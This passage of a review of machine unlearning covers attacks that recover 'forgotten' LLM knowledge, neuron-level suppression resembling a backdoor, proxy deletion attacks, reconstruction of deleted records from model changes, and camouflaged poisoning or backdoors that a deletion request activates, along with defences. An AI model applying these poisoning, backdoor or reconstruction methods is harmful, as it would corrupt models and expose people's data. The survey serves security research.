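| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70% | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that the researchers recovered facts in "up to 84.3% of tests". The figure is for RMU alone, the method with the lowest Forget Quality of the four. It means that about 270 of 320 responses, eight for each question, scored above 0.2. A response could therefore count as a success if it revealed only part of the answer.

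Some of these successes were judging errors. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on three. In two, the model had invented a wrong answer that the judge counted as a leak, and in the third, the judge missed a real leak.

A bigger gap is that the study doesn't report how a model never trained on the data about the authors would score. In the paper's main example, the unlearned model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. If a model without the data scored 60%, for instance, the fall from 87.5% to 72.8% under NPO would be more than half of the drop that perfect unlearning could achieve. Other answers are harder to explain as guesses. After AltPO, the model still named the French literary prize that the same author had supposedly won. The study therefore shows that some facts survived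 unlearning, but not how many.

TOFU may also make unlearning look more reliable than it is. *The Case for Unlearning That Removes Information from LLM Weights* reports that using facts added by fine-tuning can have this effect, although it appeared in only one data set.

Translated questions recovered far less. Only 33 of 1,116 responses passed the threshold, and the rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But the threshold here was based on the words a response shared with the reference answer, so it could miss correct answers in another script.

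### How a model hides what it knows

In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows programme published a study of 23 publicly available models that had unlearned knowledge useful for cyberattacks, as Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports. The models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, which ask a model to choose a letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

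The study describes two ways unlearning hides an answer. The methods that do best on the standard test work much like a backdoor with cybersecurity as the trigger. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, and the resulting noise disrupts the calculation of the answer. After gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR (a method designed to resist tampering), the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the last layer.

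凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study, adds that one of the tested models had about 460,000 neurons. In some models, restoring a few dozen altered neurons to their earlier state made suppressed answers rank first again. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the altered neurons were hiding the answers. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

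*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports that an outsider who sees only a model's text can work out which questions it was made to forget, partly from how strongly it refuses to answer. A company that makes its model unlearn the name of an unannounced product could therefore confirm that it is hiding something.

### Why stronger unlearning is not an easy answer

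Unlearning aggressively enough to stop the attacks can also destroy other knowledge, because facts in a language model are closely connected. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave knowledge recoverable or to destroy too much, with only a narrow and unstable range in between. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found damage that standard tests miss. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer.

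Newer methods try to remove facts more precisely. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, identify the internal representations that a fact shares with much other text and exclude them before calculating each update. They say this removes facts robustly without harming general performance. Tests have also become stricter. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores a method by the most successful of several attacks and separately checks knowledge close to the forgotten subject.

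Results still depend on the attack. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that RMU and TAR withstood simple changes to the prompt, while another method, ELM, did not. Yet RMU did worst in Gupta and colleagues' tests, which used different facts and an attacker that kept trying. Shone and Dunlap found that models treated with TAR still seemed to calculate the answer. Withstanding simple prompt changes is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

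### The proxy threat

The same connections between facts allow an attacker to destroy knowledge instead of recovering it. A network has to represent more things than it has dimensions, so its representations overlap, even for things with little obvious connection. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge superposition. In the paper's proxy attack, someone who wants a model to lose its knowledge of a company, a medical term or a demographic group requests the deletion of other, permitted entities whose representations overlap with the target's. The provider deletes the named entities and confirms that they are gone, but doesn't notice the damage to the target.

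The attacker needs no training data, only permission to request deletions and a way to measure the overlap, using either the model's own weights or a related model from the same family. In the main experiments, the attacker could choose from 100,000 entities in Wikidata, a public database. This assumption favours the attacker, since a private person can usually request the deletion of only their own data.

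Li and colleagues asked the models what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what it was associated with, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The attack lowered the average score by 0.331 for the targets and 0.082 for unrelated entities. The same number of randomly chosen deletions lowered the targets' score by only 0.052, so the choice of entities mattered far more than the number of deletions. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the targets' scores fell by between 0.145 and 0.358 when the attacker had the weights, and by between 0.09 and 0.168 when the attacker used a smaller model from the same family.

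The proposed defence, SAUP, works before and after unlearning. Beforehand, the provider checks whether the requested entities overlap with a list of protected ones. Afterwards, it trains the model again on the protected entities at risk. Ordinary training would also restore the deleted entities, because the two share representations. Let $g_V$ be the gradient for the protected entities and $g_U$ the gradient for the deleted ones. SAUP replaces $g_V$ with

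$$g_V - \max\!\left(0,\, \frac{\langle g_V, g_U \rangle}{\lVert g_U \rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

SAUP subtracts the part of the update that would bring the deleted entities back. For example, if the update is $g_V = (2, 1)$ and the direction that would restore the deleted entities is $g_U = (1, 0)$, the first component would improve recall of both protected and deleted entities, so SAUP drops it and uses $(0, 1)$. SAUP also keeps raising the loss on the deleted entities and pushes their representations away from those of the protected entities.

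The table shows scores from four of the twelve combinations of model, subject and unlearning method.

| Model, subject and method | Target: before / after attack / after SAUP | Requested entities: before / after attack / after SAUP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, demographic groups, gradient ascent | 0.850 / 0.281 / 0.781 | 0.787 / 0.382 / 0.460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general facts, NPO | 0.842 / 0.485 / 0.740 | 0.830 / 0.294 / 0.585 |
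| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical terms, NPO | 0.925 / 0.567 / 0.783 | 0.828 / 0.647 / 0.650 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general facts, gradient ascent | 0.840 / 0.695 / 0.770 | 0.828 / 0.670 / 0.690 |

SAUP recovered much of the lost knowledge in all twelve combinations, but it can also undo the requested deletion. For general facts in Llama, it reversed more than half of the requested forgetting. An honest person who asked for the same deletion would also lose the protection it gave them. The test also favours the defence, because the attacker and the provider measured overlap with the same method and threshold. The provider's check was therefore certain to flag the targets, but an attacker who chose entities just below the threshold might avoid it.

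### What a defender can rely on

Unlearning offers little protection for a secret in a model whose weights are public. Anyone can fine-tune or compress the model, and the developer can no longer filter its answers or count the attempts. A provider that keeps the weights private can filter answers, count attempts and restrict fine-tuning. Unlearning then makes some attacks harder, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the responses that reveal a secret. If the filter and the unlearning fail independently, Gupta and colleagues' figures for NPO imply that unlearning would reduce the success rate of attacks from about 8.8% to 7.3%. The gain would be smaller if the prompts that get around the unlearning also tend to get past the filter.

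Unlearning is easier to justify as one layer of defence when the aim is to make unwanted output less common in ordinary use. IBM reports that a team led by its researcher Nathalie Baracaldo reduced a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8% in 224 seconds, without loss of accuracy. Baracaldo points out that a developer can keep other defences, such as data filtering, and patch the model whenever a new problem appears. Suppression is enough here because most users aren't trying to make the model offensive.

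Keeping dangerous knowledge separate from the start may work better than unlearning it later. Anthropic and AE Studio have tested a design called GRAM, which adds groups of neurons to a model and updates only those groups during training on sensitive subjects, so the developer can later remove them. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic doesn't use the design in its production models. The developer must also know before training which subjects are sensitive, so GRAM can't help with a password that slipped into the training data unnoticed, where the safest response is to change the password.

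## What the change in a model reveals about people's data

Suppose a company publishes the average of three people's values, which is 5. One person asks for deletion, and the company performs exact unlearning by recomputing the average from scratch with the other two values. It publishes the new average, which is 3. Anyone who saw both averages can work out that the deleted value was 9, because the three values add up to 15 and the remaining two add up to 6.

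Exact unlearning guarantees that the new model does not depend on the deleted record. It doesn't stop the difference between the old and new models from revealing that record, and in this example the difference comes entirely from the record. An attacker needs access to both versions to exploit this. Anyone who downloaded the weights before the deletion still has them, and a user of an online service can save its earlier answers.

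### From an average to a regression

The same subtraction works on a model fitted by least squares. For a person with features $x_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the model predicts $x_i \cdot \theta$, and the gradient of half the squared error is $x_i(x_i \cdot \theta - y_i)$. Training ends where the gradients of all the records add up to zero. Let $\theta$ be the weights before the deletion of record $(x, y)$ and $\theta'$ the weights after retraining. Then

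$$\sum_{D_r} x_i(x_i \cdot \theta - y_i) + x(x \cdot \theta - y) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{D_r} x_i(x_i \cdot \theta' - y_i) = 0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the outcomes of everyone who stayed:

$$H'(\theta' - \theta) = x\,(x \cdot \theta - y), \qquad H' = \sum_{D_r} x_i x_i^\top$$

$H'$ is the curvature of the loss on the retain set. The right-hand side is the deleted record $x$ multiplied by a number, the old model's error on that record. Multiplying the change in weights by $H'$ therefore gives a multiple of $x$. Most regressions include an intercept, which is equivalent to a feature that equals 1 for every record, so dividing the vector by its entry for that feature gives $x$.

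For example, a firm fits a line to the salaries of four employees, in thousands, and publishes "15 plus 8 for each year of service". One employee withdraws, and the new line is "20 plus 2 for each year". The other three have served 0, 1 and 2 years, so

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-6\\5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-15\\-3\end{pmatrix}=-3\begin{pmatrix}5\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

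The employee who withdrew had served 5 years. The old line predicted a salary of 55 for that length of service and was 3 too low, so the salary was 58.

An attacker usually doesn't know $H'$, because it depends on the data of the people who stayed. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimated it from public records of similar people. The estimate only has to be right up to a constant factor, because dividing by the intercept entry cancels the scale. They trained regression models to predict income from American census data for New York, California and Texas, then removed one person at a time and retrained from scratch. Their attack reconstructed the features of the deleted records almost perfectly.

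These models had seemed safe because they explained only about 28% to 35% of the variation in income, and because a likelihood-ratio test on a single version of the model identified who was in the training data barely better than chance. People whose records were well hidden in the original model therefore exposed their data by asking for it to be removed.

For other kinds of model, an attacker who has both sets of weights can rearrange the influence-function formula to estimate the gradient of the deleted record $z$:

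$$\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) \approx nH(\theta' - \theta)$$

In a classifier with one linear layer, this gradient reveals the deleted record's label as well as its features, because only the intercept entry for that record's class is negative. If the model first transforms its input in a fixed way, the attacker recovers the transformed record and then searches for an input that would produce it.

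Bertran and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from CIFAR-10 in this way, although the classifier classified only about half of new images correctly. The formula is only approximate for classifiers, and the reconstructions were less exact than for regression. For a support vector machine with transformed inputs, trained on the census data, the attack did about as well as simply choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most.

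### Recovering images from deep networks

A deep network's curvature matrix is too large to write out, and retraining adds random differences unrelated to the deleted record. Approximate unlearning avoids most of that randomness, which makes the attack easier. After one step of gradient ascent on a single record, the change in weights is that record's gradient multiplied by the step size.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, consider a developer who uploads a model to a hosting company and later replaces it with an unlearned version. The host never sees the training data but has both sets of weights. To recover a deleted image, it starts from an arbitrary image $x'$, computes the gradient $g'$ that this image would produce in the original model, and adjusts the image to minimise

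$$-\cos(g', g^*) + \alpha \, \mathrm{TV}(x')$$

Here $g^*$ is the gradient estimated from the change in weights. $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the second term favours smooth pictures over noise. The cosine compares only directions, so the host doesn't need to know the size of the unlearning step. The technique comes from research on federated learning, where a server can reconstruct participants' data from the gradients they send.

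Hu and colleagues tested networks trained on public images and then fine-tuned on private ones. When the developer unlearned one image by adding its gradient back to the weights, the host recovered pictures in which the object was recognisable. This is close to the best case for an attacker, because that unlearning method practically reveals the gradient. After retraining, which here meant repeating the fine-tuning without the image, the recovered pictures were recognisable only when the private training set was tiny. With eight training images, they were about as close to the originals as those recovered after approximate unlearning. Longer fine-tuning made recovery harder after either method.

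Deleting many images together also made recovery harder, but not impossible. From a batch of 128 deleted images, Hu and colleagues show five reconstructions with recognisable content, including a cat's eye. They chose these five for their clarity, so the examples do not indicate how many people in such a batch would be exposed.

### Comparing only the answers

An ordinary user of the hosted model can't see its weights but can still learn something from the change in its answers. Hu and colleagues' user starts from random noise and creates ten images for each class that the original model assigns to that class with a confidence of at least 99.9%. After the deletion, the user submits the same images again and looks for the class whose confidence has fallen most. In a model fine-tuned on 512 photographs in ten classes, this identified the class of the deleted images as follows:

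| Share of the class deleted | Approximate unlearning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (about 5 images) | 9 of 10 classes | 3 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 100% | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The class of a few photographs is hardly a secret, but in a medical model it could be a diagnosis.

A user who already has someone's record can try to find out whether that person withdrew it from a model's training data. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train imitation models on similar data, then delete one record from each and retrain. They submit the deleted record to both versions of the model and save the two lists of class probabilities. They do the same with records that no imitation model was trained on, then train a classifier to tell the deleted records from these. The classifier works best with the difference between the two lists when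 the models hardly memorise individual records, but does better with both lists in full when they memorise heavily.

The table compares this attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model alone. Each figure is the probability that an attack ranks a random deleted record above a random unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The operator retrained from scratch in every case.

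| Data and model | Original model only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY (records with 169 features), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Adult (income records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult, small neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |

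Access to both versions made the largest difference for simple models. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees are vulnerable because deleting one record can change the tree's structure. The two small neural networks revealed almost nothing. The attack was also weaker against SISA, where averaging the answers of five models dilutes the effect of retraining one. However, the attacker doesn't need inside knowledge of the training data. Imitation models that used data from New York scored 0.931 against a decision tree for Los Angeles, almost as high as the 0.944 they scored against one for New York.

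### People who did not ask for deletion

In these examples, the people whose data leaked had all asked for deletion. They could in principle weigh the risk first, but the people who stay in the training set have no say in other people's deletions. Carlini and colleagues found that removing some photographs could expose others to an attack that uses only the final model. An attacker who sees the model both before and after the deletion may learn more.

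In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to identify retained training records by how little the model's predictions for them change after unlearning. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 5% of the images. Predictions for images the network had memorised stayed fairly stable, while those for unseen images tended to shift more. If a model's confidence in the right answer falls from 0.98 to 0.97 for one patient's record and from 0.80 to 0.70 for another's, the first record is more likely to be in the training data. The attack applies a likelihood-ratio test to these changes in confidence.

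Xue and colleagues state that the second model adds information exactly when these changes have different distributions for retained and unseen records. That condition is not sufficient, because the distributions might differ even if the attacker could calculate the new model's answers from the old one's, in which case the second model would add nothing. The gain from the second model can also be small. Chen and colleagues tried their own attack on retained records after a single deletion and scored below 0.6 for every model, though this was better than with the original model alone.

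Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker requested the deletion and can query both versions of the model. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, consider an attacker who contributes records in order to delete them later. A published median shows how this can work. (The numbers here are an illustration, not the paper's construction.) Five people hold the values 12, 17, 23, 31 and 38, and an attacker holds four values of 100. The attacker deletes these two at a time, and the operator computes the median afresh each time:

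| Attacker's values left | Values in the data | Published median |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12, 17, 23, 31, 38, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 38 |
| 2 | 12, 17, 23, 31, 38, 100, 100 | 31 |
| 0 | 12, 17, 23, 31, 38 | 23 |

The attacker now has the exact values of three people, none of whom asked for anything. The first median revealed only one of them.

One could object that the median is a poor example, because publishing an exact median always reveals somebody's value. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove their main result for a task that an operator can perform privately as long as nobody deletes anything. The standard of privacy is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result. For every set of outcomes $T$ and every record $z$,

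$$P(A(D) \in T) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P(A(D \setminus \{z\}) \in T) + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two data sets exchanged. An operator usually achieves this by adding random noise. Certified removal uses a similar bound, but compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Differential privacy compares a model trained on the record with one trained without it.

### How deletions become questions

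An early version of the construction, adapted from work by Jain and co-workers, uses a dataset of whole numbers from 1 to $n$, some of which occur several times. The task is to report approximately how many of these numbers occur a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 (2, 5, 8, 11 and so on). Adding or removing one record changes the result by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to protect everyone.

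Other people hold a secret set in which each number occurs at most once. The attacker holds $3n$ copies of every number and wants to know how many numbers on a list are in the secret set. The attacker deletes two copies of each listed number, so the attacker's remaining copies leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. If a number is also in the secret set, the extra copy makes the remainder 2, and the number enters the published count. The count therefore equals the number of listed numbers in the secret set, apart from the noise. Deleting a third copy of each listed number returns the attacker's remainders to 0, so the attacker can ask about another list.

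Dwork and Yekhanin showed in 2008 that approximate answers to $n$ well-chosen questions of this kind are enough to reconstruct nearly the whole secret set. This attacker would need $3n^2$ records, far more than everyone else has.

The final version needs far fewer, because the questions are part of the task. The data include blank records, and the number of blanks determines which batch of questions the operator must answer. The attacker holds only blanks, and each time it deletes a fixed number of them, the operator must move on to the next batch. Each batch is small enough to answer with differential privacy, but together the batches contain the $n$ answers that reveal the secret set.

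The theorem has two parts. First, a differentially private algorithm can solve the task once with high probability, with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ that shrink towards zero as the data set grows. Second, if the operator must solve the task again after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of the other records, whichever algorithm the operator uses. The number of records the attacker needs must grow with the data set, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly (written $\omega(1)$).

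The second part assumes that every published answer stays accurate and the attacker sees them all. An operator who protects the whole series of answers together can stop the attack, but only by adding so much noise that the answers no longer solve the task. The first part uses a weaker $\delta$ than is standard, though Cohen and colleagues show that a stricter one is possible if the attacker holds more records, on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. The result applies in the limit of very large data sets and does not give the number of deletions for a data set of, say, a million records.

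The theorem shows that perfect retraining cannot serve as a definition of privacy for people whose data remains in the training set, since it allows almost all of the data to leak when a single private answer would protect it. Nobody would set the theorem's task in practice, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary image classifier leaks its training set after a few deletions.

Cohen and colleagues also give a more natural example, a program that divides numbers into two clusters and publishes the average of each. The attacker controls some of the numbers and deletes them one by one. Deleting a high number lowers the upper cluster's average, and a number near the boundary may then move from the lower cluster to the upper. If exactly one number moves, the attacker can calculate it from the lower cluster's averages and sizes before and after, as in the example of the three values. The program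 doesn't publish the sizes, but the attacker can usually work them out because they must be whole numbers. In simulations, the attacker learned other people's numbers this way several times during the deletions.

### A definition that protects those who stay

Cohen and colleagues propose that deletions should reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first release and the deleted records already reveal. They call an algorithm $k$-undeleted-safe if a simulator, which is a procedure without access to the remaining data, can imitate everything the operator publishes during up to $k$ deletions:

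$$\mathrm{Sim}(A(D), y_1, \dots, y_k) \approx \big(A(D),\, A(D, y_1),\, \dots,\, A(D, y_1, \dots, y_k)\big)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the deleted records, and $A(D, y_1)$ is what the operator publishes after deleting the first. If the simulator can produce the whole series, the attacker could too, and therefore learns nothing from the operator's later releases. Stronger versions cover an attacker who chooses each deletion after seeing the previous result.

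An exact total satisfies the definition, because subtracting the deleted values from the first total gives every later one. A public bulletin board from which people can withdraw their messages satisfies it too. Several older definitions of deletion rule out both, because other people inevitably see an effect of a message or a value before its owner withdraws it. Cao and Yang's method of subtracting from stored counts also satisfies the newer definition, provided that the operator publishes the counts (with noise, if they are sensitive). The exact median fails. If deleting some values of 100 lowers the median from 38 to 31, nobody can work out the new median from the old one and the deleted values.

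For functions like the median, the operator can publish noisy counts of how many values lie in each range, subtract deleted values from those counts, and estimate the median from what remains. The noise protects everyone who stays. The operator adds it only once, so the error doesn't grow with the number of deletions. Another version of the proposal allows a specified amount of extra leakage when complete protection is impossible.

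By design, the definition doesn't limit what the first release reveals or protect the people who leave, so the exact total still exposes the deleted 9. It also doesn't require the operator to delete anything. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, an operator who publishes a result once and ignores every deletion request satisfies it. The definition can therefore only supplement a requirement to remove the record's influence.

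The definition reverses the usual ranking of unlearning methods for neural networks. Plain gradient ascent computes the new weights from the old weights and the deleted record alone, so an attacker who already has both learns nothing new about anyone else. This kind of change in weights also let Hu and colleagues reconstruct the deleted image. Retraining hides the deleted image better, but the new weights depend on the retained data in ways the simulator generally can't reproduce.

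### How well the defences work

The simplest defence is to return only the predicted label. One deletion rarely changes a label, so in Chen and colleagues' tests this reduced the attack's score from between 0.92 and 0.98 to at most 0.55. Returning the top label with its confidence hardly helped, as the score stayed at about 0.9 or above. But Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees only labels can still estimate the confidence by submitting many variations of the same input, and they didn't test their attack with this addition. Liu and colleagues' survey of threats also lists a published attack on unlearning that uses only labels. Chen and colleagues' scores are averages, so a few people could be badly exposed even if the score is low.

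Withholding confidence scores doesn't protect against a host or anyone else who has the weights. Hu and colleagues tried altering the unlearned model before its release, and conclude that every alteration reduces accuracy too much. Their averages don't support this conclusion for every alteration. They consider a reconstruction too blurred to be useful when its perceptual distance from the original reaches 0.5. Adding noise to the unlearning step never raised the distance that far, even when accuracy fell by 14%. Continuing to train on 100 additional images raised it to 0.56 and made the model 6% more accurate. This looks promising, although the gain in accuracy may mean that the model had been undertrained, and Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who takes the extra training into account.

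Batching deletions makes it harder to tell whose record caused which change. In least squares, deleting several records at once gives

$$H'(\theta' - \theta) = \sum_j x_j\,(x_j \cdot \theta - y_j)$$

and many different sets of records produce the same sum. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten records together instead of one, their attack's score against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. Batching also reduces the number of versions available for comparison. In the median example, deleting all four of the attacker's values at once would reveal 38 and 23 but not 31.

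The protection depends on the other requests in the batch being genuine. An attacker who submits nine of ten requests knows nine of the terms in that sum and can subtract them, which leaves the tenth person's record as exposed as if it had been deleted alone. An operator can make this harder by waiting for requests from many unrelated people, but this delays everyone's deletion.

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a proven guarantee. Chen and colleagues trained both versions of a logistic regression with it, and their attack's score fell to about 0.52 at $\epsilon = 4.64$. An $\epsilon$ that large guarantees very little, since it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 100. The test therefore shows only that this attack failed. Smaller values of $\epsilon$ give a stronger guarantee but need more noise, and *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes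 that differential privacy lowers the model's performance.

The guarantee also weakens for people whose records stay in the training data. If the operator retrains after each deletion, with fresh noise and the same $\epsilon$ every time, a record deleted after the first release has affected only that release, so its bound remains $\epsilon$. But a record that stays through 20 deletions has affected 21 releases, and its standard bound is $21\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the permitted factor grows from 1.1 to about 8. Adding noise once and then subtracting deleted values avoids this growth, but it only works for models that the operator can compute from a manageable set of totals, which excludes neural networks trained in the usual way.

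## Hidden poison that a deletion request activates

Besides revealing data, a deletion can change a model in a way that an attacker planned when contributing training records. Suppose a website publishes the average of four honest ratings, which is 4. An attacker adds a 0 and an 8, which leaves the average at 4. When the attacker withdraws the 8, the website correctly recomputes the average from the five remaining ratings, and it falls to 3.2.

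Here the 0 is the poison and the 8 is a camouflage sample, which is training data that hides the poison's effect until someone deletes the sample. Di, Douglas and colleagues introduced this attack on image classifiers in *Hidden Poison* (2023). Their attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image at a time the attacker chooses. In their example, a social network uses a classifier to label images as safe or unsafe. The attacker contributes poison and camouflage, waits until just before an election, and requests deletion of the camouflage. The classifier then labels a compromising image of a politician as safe. Ordinary poisoning takes effect as soon as the operator deploys the model, so the attacker has little control over the timing.

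### How the camouflage cancels the poison

The cancellation is exact in one simple case. Suppose a classifier gives each image $x$ a score $f(x)$, the label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is $-y f(x)$. For every poison image, the attacker adds the same image with the opposite label. The two losses add up to

$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

whatever the weights are, so their gradients cancel as well. Training on the whole set proceeds as if neither image were there. But few models use this loss, and an operator could find the pairs by searching for identical images with different labels.

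For ordinary networks, Di and colleagues use gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew, to make the camouflage as well as the poison. If $x_t$ is the target image, $y$ a label for it and $\delta_i$ the slight alteration to photograph $x_i$, the attacker minimises

$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta L(x_t, y),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i)\Big)$$

The attacker does this once for the poison, with $y$ as the wrong label, and once for the camouflage, with $y$ as the correct one. In one run, the attacker wanted the model to classify a photograph of a deer as a bird. The poison was a set of altered bird photographs, and the camouflage was a set of altered deer photographs. The attacker computes the poison on a model trained on clean data, and the camouflage on a model already trained on the poison. No pixel changes by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, and all the labels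 are correct, so a person checking the images should find nothing wrong.

The gradients match at only one set of weights, but training passes through many. The cancellation is therefore approximate, and it sometimes fails.

### Success before and after the deletion

Di and colleagues tested six networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker controlled 300 poison images and 300 camouflage images, with each group making up 0.6% of the training set. They ran the attack five times on each network, using a different target image each time. After the deletion request, they retrained the network from scratch without the camouflage images.

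| Network | Runs in which the poison worked after deletion | Runs in which the camouflage had also hidden it before |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The complete attack therefore worked in 14 of 30 runs. The paper's percentages are higher because they count the camouflage only in runs where the poison worked. For ResNet-34, the camouflage success rate is at least 70% in the text but 50% in the detailed results. The networks' overall accuracy didn't fall noticeably in any of these tests, so the operator would not have detected the attack by monitoring it.

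The attacker has to balance the amounts of poison and camouflage. With 1% poison and 1% camouflage on ResNet-18, the poison worked in all five runs and the camouflage hid it in four. With 2% poison and the same amount of camouflage, the camouflage hid it in only one. The attack needed a much larger share of the training data on two smaller datasets of larger photographs. The attacker controlled about 13% of the training set there, and the poison worked in at most half the runs.

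Di and colleagues argue that a low success rate is no real protection, because an attacker can prepare several versions, test them privately and submit one that works. With a 20% chance per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. But each run in their experiments also had a new target, so the results don't show that repeated attempts on one difficult image would eventually succeed.

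### Why exact retraining does not help

Retraining can fail to remove ordinary poison if the operator has found only part of it. In this attack, the operator has no reason to look for poison. The forget set contains only the camouflage, and the poison is in the retain set with everyone else's data. Retraining on the retain set, which is the usual standard for good unlearning, therefore produces the model the attacker wanted, and the operator would be safer ignoring the deletion request.

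A certificate of removal doesn't help either, because it limits how far the attack's success rate can fall below the rate for retrained models. Suppose the attack would succeed on 60% of retrained models. Certified removal at $\epsilon = 1$ keeps the probability for unlearned models within a factor of 2.7 of that, so the attack must succeed on at least 22% of them. An unlearning method that imitates retraining more closely activates the poison more reliably, and at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the minimum rises to 54%.

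Di and colleagues also tested amnesiac unlearning, an approximate method that stores the weight change from each training batch and later subtracts the changes from batches that contained the deleted data. The attack worked in 40% of the runs. This is weak evidence about realistic models, because the attacked networks were only 72% to 77% accurate, compared with 91% for the clean network.

### Backdoors that need less knowledge of the model

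The attacker must know the model's architecture and be able to obtain gradients from a trained copy to compute the images for Hidden Poison. The attack makes the model misclassify one image. Later attacks use the same plan to hide a backdoor, which affects any image with the trigger, and most need less knowledge.

*Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes BAU, an attack that needs no access to the model or knowledge of other people's data. The trigger is a small white square in the corner of the image. The poison images have the square and the attacker's label, and the camouflage images have a more opaque square and their correct labels. While both are in the training set, the model learns that the square doesn't reliably indicate the attacker's label.

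For CIFAR-10, BAU used 300 poison and 100 camouflage images. Zhang and colleagues deleted the camouflage images in ten equal batches and retrained the model after each one. The backdoor stayed nearly inactive through the first deletion requests. The attack success rate was 0.5% at the start, 5.2% after half the camouflage was deleted, 40.2% after 80% and 77.7% after all of it.

A version of the attack aimed at a single image needs very little data. The attacker submits five noisy copies of the image with the wrong label and 10 to 15 with the right one. The correctly labelled copies outnumber the mislabelled ones until the attacker requests the deletion of the correct ones. On four image collections, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

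SISA makes BAU harder because the attacker has to supply enough poison for each shard's model. With nine shards on CIFAR-10, the attacker needed 1,500 poison and 1,000 camouflage images. However, sharding as a defence also reduced the model's accuracy from 87.2% to 78.4%.

*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) reduces the number of camouflage images needed by making each one more effective. Like BAU, it starts from correctly labelled images with the trigger. It then uses influence functions to estimate how changing the pixels of a camouflage image would affect the model's loss on the poison, and alters the image to raise that loss. The attacker doesn't have the real model, so they make these estimates on a publicly available network adapted to the task with similar data. In the experiments, this data was a tenth of the victim's own training set, which favours the attacker.

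With 600 poison and 200 camouflage images on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 21.9% before deletion and 100% after retraining. The attack also worked when the operator used approximate unlearning, with a success rate of 80.4% for PUMA, a method based on influence functions, and 83.6% for GBU, which uses gradients. Some other triggers needed far more data than the 5% limit that Huang and colleagues set, up to 13% in one case.

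Backdoors gradually fade when a service keeps training its model on new data, but the deletion can revive them. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% about 20 training passes after the attacker stopped supplying poison. Deleting the camouflage at that point restored the backdoor, and its success rate took about 80 more passes to fall below 50% again.

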